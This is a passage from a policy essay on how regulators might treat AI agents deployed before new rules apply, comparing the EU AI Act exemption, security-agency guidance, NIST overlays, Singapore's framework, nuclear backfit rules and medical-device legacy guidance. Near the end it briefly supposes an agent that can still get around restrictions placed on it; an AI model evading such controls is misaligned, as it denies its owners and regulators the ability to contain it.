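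Defenders of the exemption argue that a company that lawfully bought or built a system should be able to keep using it without having to guess what a later law will require. The original Act gives this legal certainty as a reason for the exemption, along with time to adapt and continuity of service. The argument is particularly strong while most of the standards are missing, because a company can't easily redesign an agent to meet an unfinished standard.

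It is a much better argument for a delay than for a permanent exemption. A deadline several years away also gives companies certainty, and the Act already sets one for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act justifies this stricter treatment by public accountability, which is a fair reason to expect more of governments. But a person wrongly rejected by a hiring agent loses the job whether the employer is a shop or a city.

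### Advice from six security agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published joint guidance that applies to both new and already deployed agents but is not legally binding. Their strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend several overlapping layers of defence, and advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards mature.

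The guidance says that agents increasingly support mission-critical functions in critical infrastructure and defence. Some organisations must therefore already be using agents for work that the agencies advise against. The guidance doesn't say whether they should withdraw those agents at once, restrict them, or keep them running behind extra controls while they build a replacement.

The agencies' main advice follows an agent through design, development, deployment and operation. This helps someone starting a project, but the agencies recommend beginning with limited access, which the owner of a running agent can no longer do. The owner can still restrict the agent, and one recommendation is to use continuous evaluation to decide when to reduce its autonomy and access after failures.

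Some of the agencies' most useful advice for older agents is in the section on design. They recommend keeping a trusted register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any key that isn't registered. If the refund agent's owner did this at the payment service, the old script would stop working on the first day. One of the agencies' invented scenarios also shows how an agent can become riskier after launch. A company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only at launch, other agents gradually come to rely on it, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool gains the purchasing agent's power to approve payments.

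### The United States and Singapore

US federal agencies choose their security controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls, modifying them and filling in details. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes two planned overlays for agents, one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together. As of 2 December 2026, the project's page had no draft of either.

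When the overlays arrive, existing agents may have little time to comply. Circular A-130, a 2016 policy from the White House budget office, gives federal agencies one year to make existing systems comply with a new NIST standard or guideline, unless the office directs otherwise. New systems, and old ones undergoing significant changes, must comply as soon as they go into use. A significant change therefore ends the grace period, as it does the EU exemption. Agencies have little reason to put off a useful control, since they would gain at most a year. Private companies can ignore the catalogue unless a contract or another rule requires it. New York City's hiring law covers old and new tools alike because it requires a new audit every year.

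Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls throughout its life, and give users the information they need to use it responsibly. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and notes that people may trust an agent too readily.

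Like the six agencies' guidance, the framework works best for someone who hasn't started yet. But its first step is still useful for the refund agent. The owner can list what the agent is able to do and remove whatever it doesn't need, even if this should have happened in 2025.

### How the US decided when to change old nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have dealt with old designs for much longer. American nuclear plants run for decades, and engineers keep discovering hazards that the original designers missed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a change it imposes on an approved plant a "backfit", and the rule 10 CFR 50.109 limits when it may require one. Under the version adopted in 1988, the NRC has to show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the plant.

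The test doesn't apply when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The NRC must then require the change whatever it costs. A plant also can't use the test to avoid rules it should already have been following. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it might have let the NRC consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The 1988 version made clear that the NRC couldn't do so.

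The NRC's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident shows how the rule works. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare extra equipment and procedures for keeping reactors cool after losing power. It treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so the benefits didn't have to exceed the costs. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of certain reactors, to trap radioactive material. The staff argued that other considerations justified the filters even though the quantified benefits did not cover the costs, but the commissioners did not order them.

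For agents, a rule like this would set a minimum that every agent must meet and require further improvements only if they were worth their cost. The minimum might be that the owner knows which keys the agent holds, can stop it, and keeps a record the agent can't alter. The owner would have to change or stop an old agent that didn't meet this minimum, however inconvenient that was.

The cost-benefit part would be harder to copy. In the earlier example, a gateway saved the refund agent's owner $7,600 a month, or about $91,000 a year. If half of the blocked refunds came back through the old script, the saving fell to about $46,000. A gateway that cost $60,000 a year would pass the test on the first figure and fail on the second, and the owner might not know which was right. The harm to people whom a hiring agent wrongly rejects is much harder to measure in dollars than refunds are.

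The NRC also oversees fewer than a hundred operating reactors, and its inspectors know each plant. No regulator could analyse every agent individually, so it would have to set requirements for groups, such as all agents that reject job applicants. The nuclear rule also puts the burden of proof on the regulator. That is reasonable when the regulator approved the original design, but no regulator approved the hiring agent.

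### How medical device regulators handle ageing equipment

Hospitals often use infusion pumps and scanners long after the software inside them has become unsafe to connect to a network. The 2023 guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defines a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current cybersecurity threats. The definition doesn't depend on age, so even a new pump could be a legacy device on the day it was sold.

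The guidance divides a device's life into four stages: development, support, limited support and end of support. During limited support, the manufacturer no longer sells the device but still provides some security help, though it may be unable to fix everything. After support ends, the hospital takes over responsibility for the risk. The manufacturer should announce these dates well ahead so that hospitals can budget for replacements, and should suggest compensating controls, such as moving the device to a separate part of the network.

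This would suit agents quite well, because a supplier could announce when it will stop maintaining an agent's harness or the model version inside it, and the owner could plan the redesign around that date. The definition is also better than the EU's cut-off because it depends on whether anyone can protect the system rather than on when the first unit was sold.

However, the guidance isn't binding, and a hospital that can't afford a new scanner may keep using the old one after support ends. It often has good reason to, because patients need the scans. Most companies could manage without an agent more easily than a hospital could without a scanner. If the hiring agent stopped, recruiters would have to read the CVs themselves, which would be slow and expensive but rarely dangerous.

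### Which option suits which agent?

The permanent exemption is the cheapest option, and it avoids making companies write documents that protect nobody. It is reasonable for agents that can do little harm, and the EU already leaves most of those out of its high-risk rules. It has a serious flaw for agents that decide who gets a job or a loan, because their owners may have to leave them unchanged to keep the exemption. A fixed end date would remove most of that problem. If the hiring agent had to comply by August 2030 anyway, its owner would lose less than three years of exemption by adding recruiter approval in 2028, and would lose none if the law allowed changes that only restrict the agent.

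Regulators could instead accept compensating controls for a limited time, using criteria like those of the payment card industry. The hiring agent could keep ranking applicants until a set date if recruiters approved every rejection and the company tested whether they noticed planted mistakes. This fits agents that are useful and reasonably easy to contain, and it gives the owner a reason to improve them now. The danger is that temporary permission becomes permanent. The EU has just postponed its deadline for hiring systems by 16 months, so companies may well expect another delay. Permission should therefore end automatically unless the owner produces new evidence.

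Restricting an agent to lower-risk tasks requires less evidence, because the owner only has to show that it can no longer do the dangerous ones. The AI Act also gives owners a reason to do this, since a listed system may fall outside the high-risk rules if it performs only a preparatory task, poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people. A hiring agent that ranks applicants would almost certainly not qualify, but one that only put CVs into a standard format might. The restriction has to be real, because an agent that merely "recommends" rejections changes little for applicants if a busy recruiter accepts all of them.

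Withdrawal makes sense when the possible harm is severe and irreversible and the owner can't show that any control prevents it. It can be temporary, like OpenAI's pauses in training its strongest models. The main risk of withdrawal is to people who depend on the agent. A regulator could order a hiring agent to stop within a day, but a hospital whose agent allocates beds would need time to bring back staff who know how to do it by hand. In such a case, it is usually better to restrict the agent first, then withdraw it if it can still get around the restrictions.

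None of these options works for an agent that the regulator doesn't know about. The EU could ask operators of exempt high-risk systems to register them, with the date of first use and a list of later changes, without imposing the rest of the Act. Registration alone wouldn't make the hiring agent fairer, and the entries could easily go unread. But it would let a regulator see how many old systems remain in use and how much they have changed, which it would need to know to set a sensible end date.
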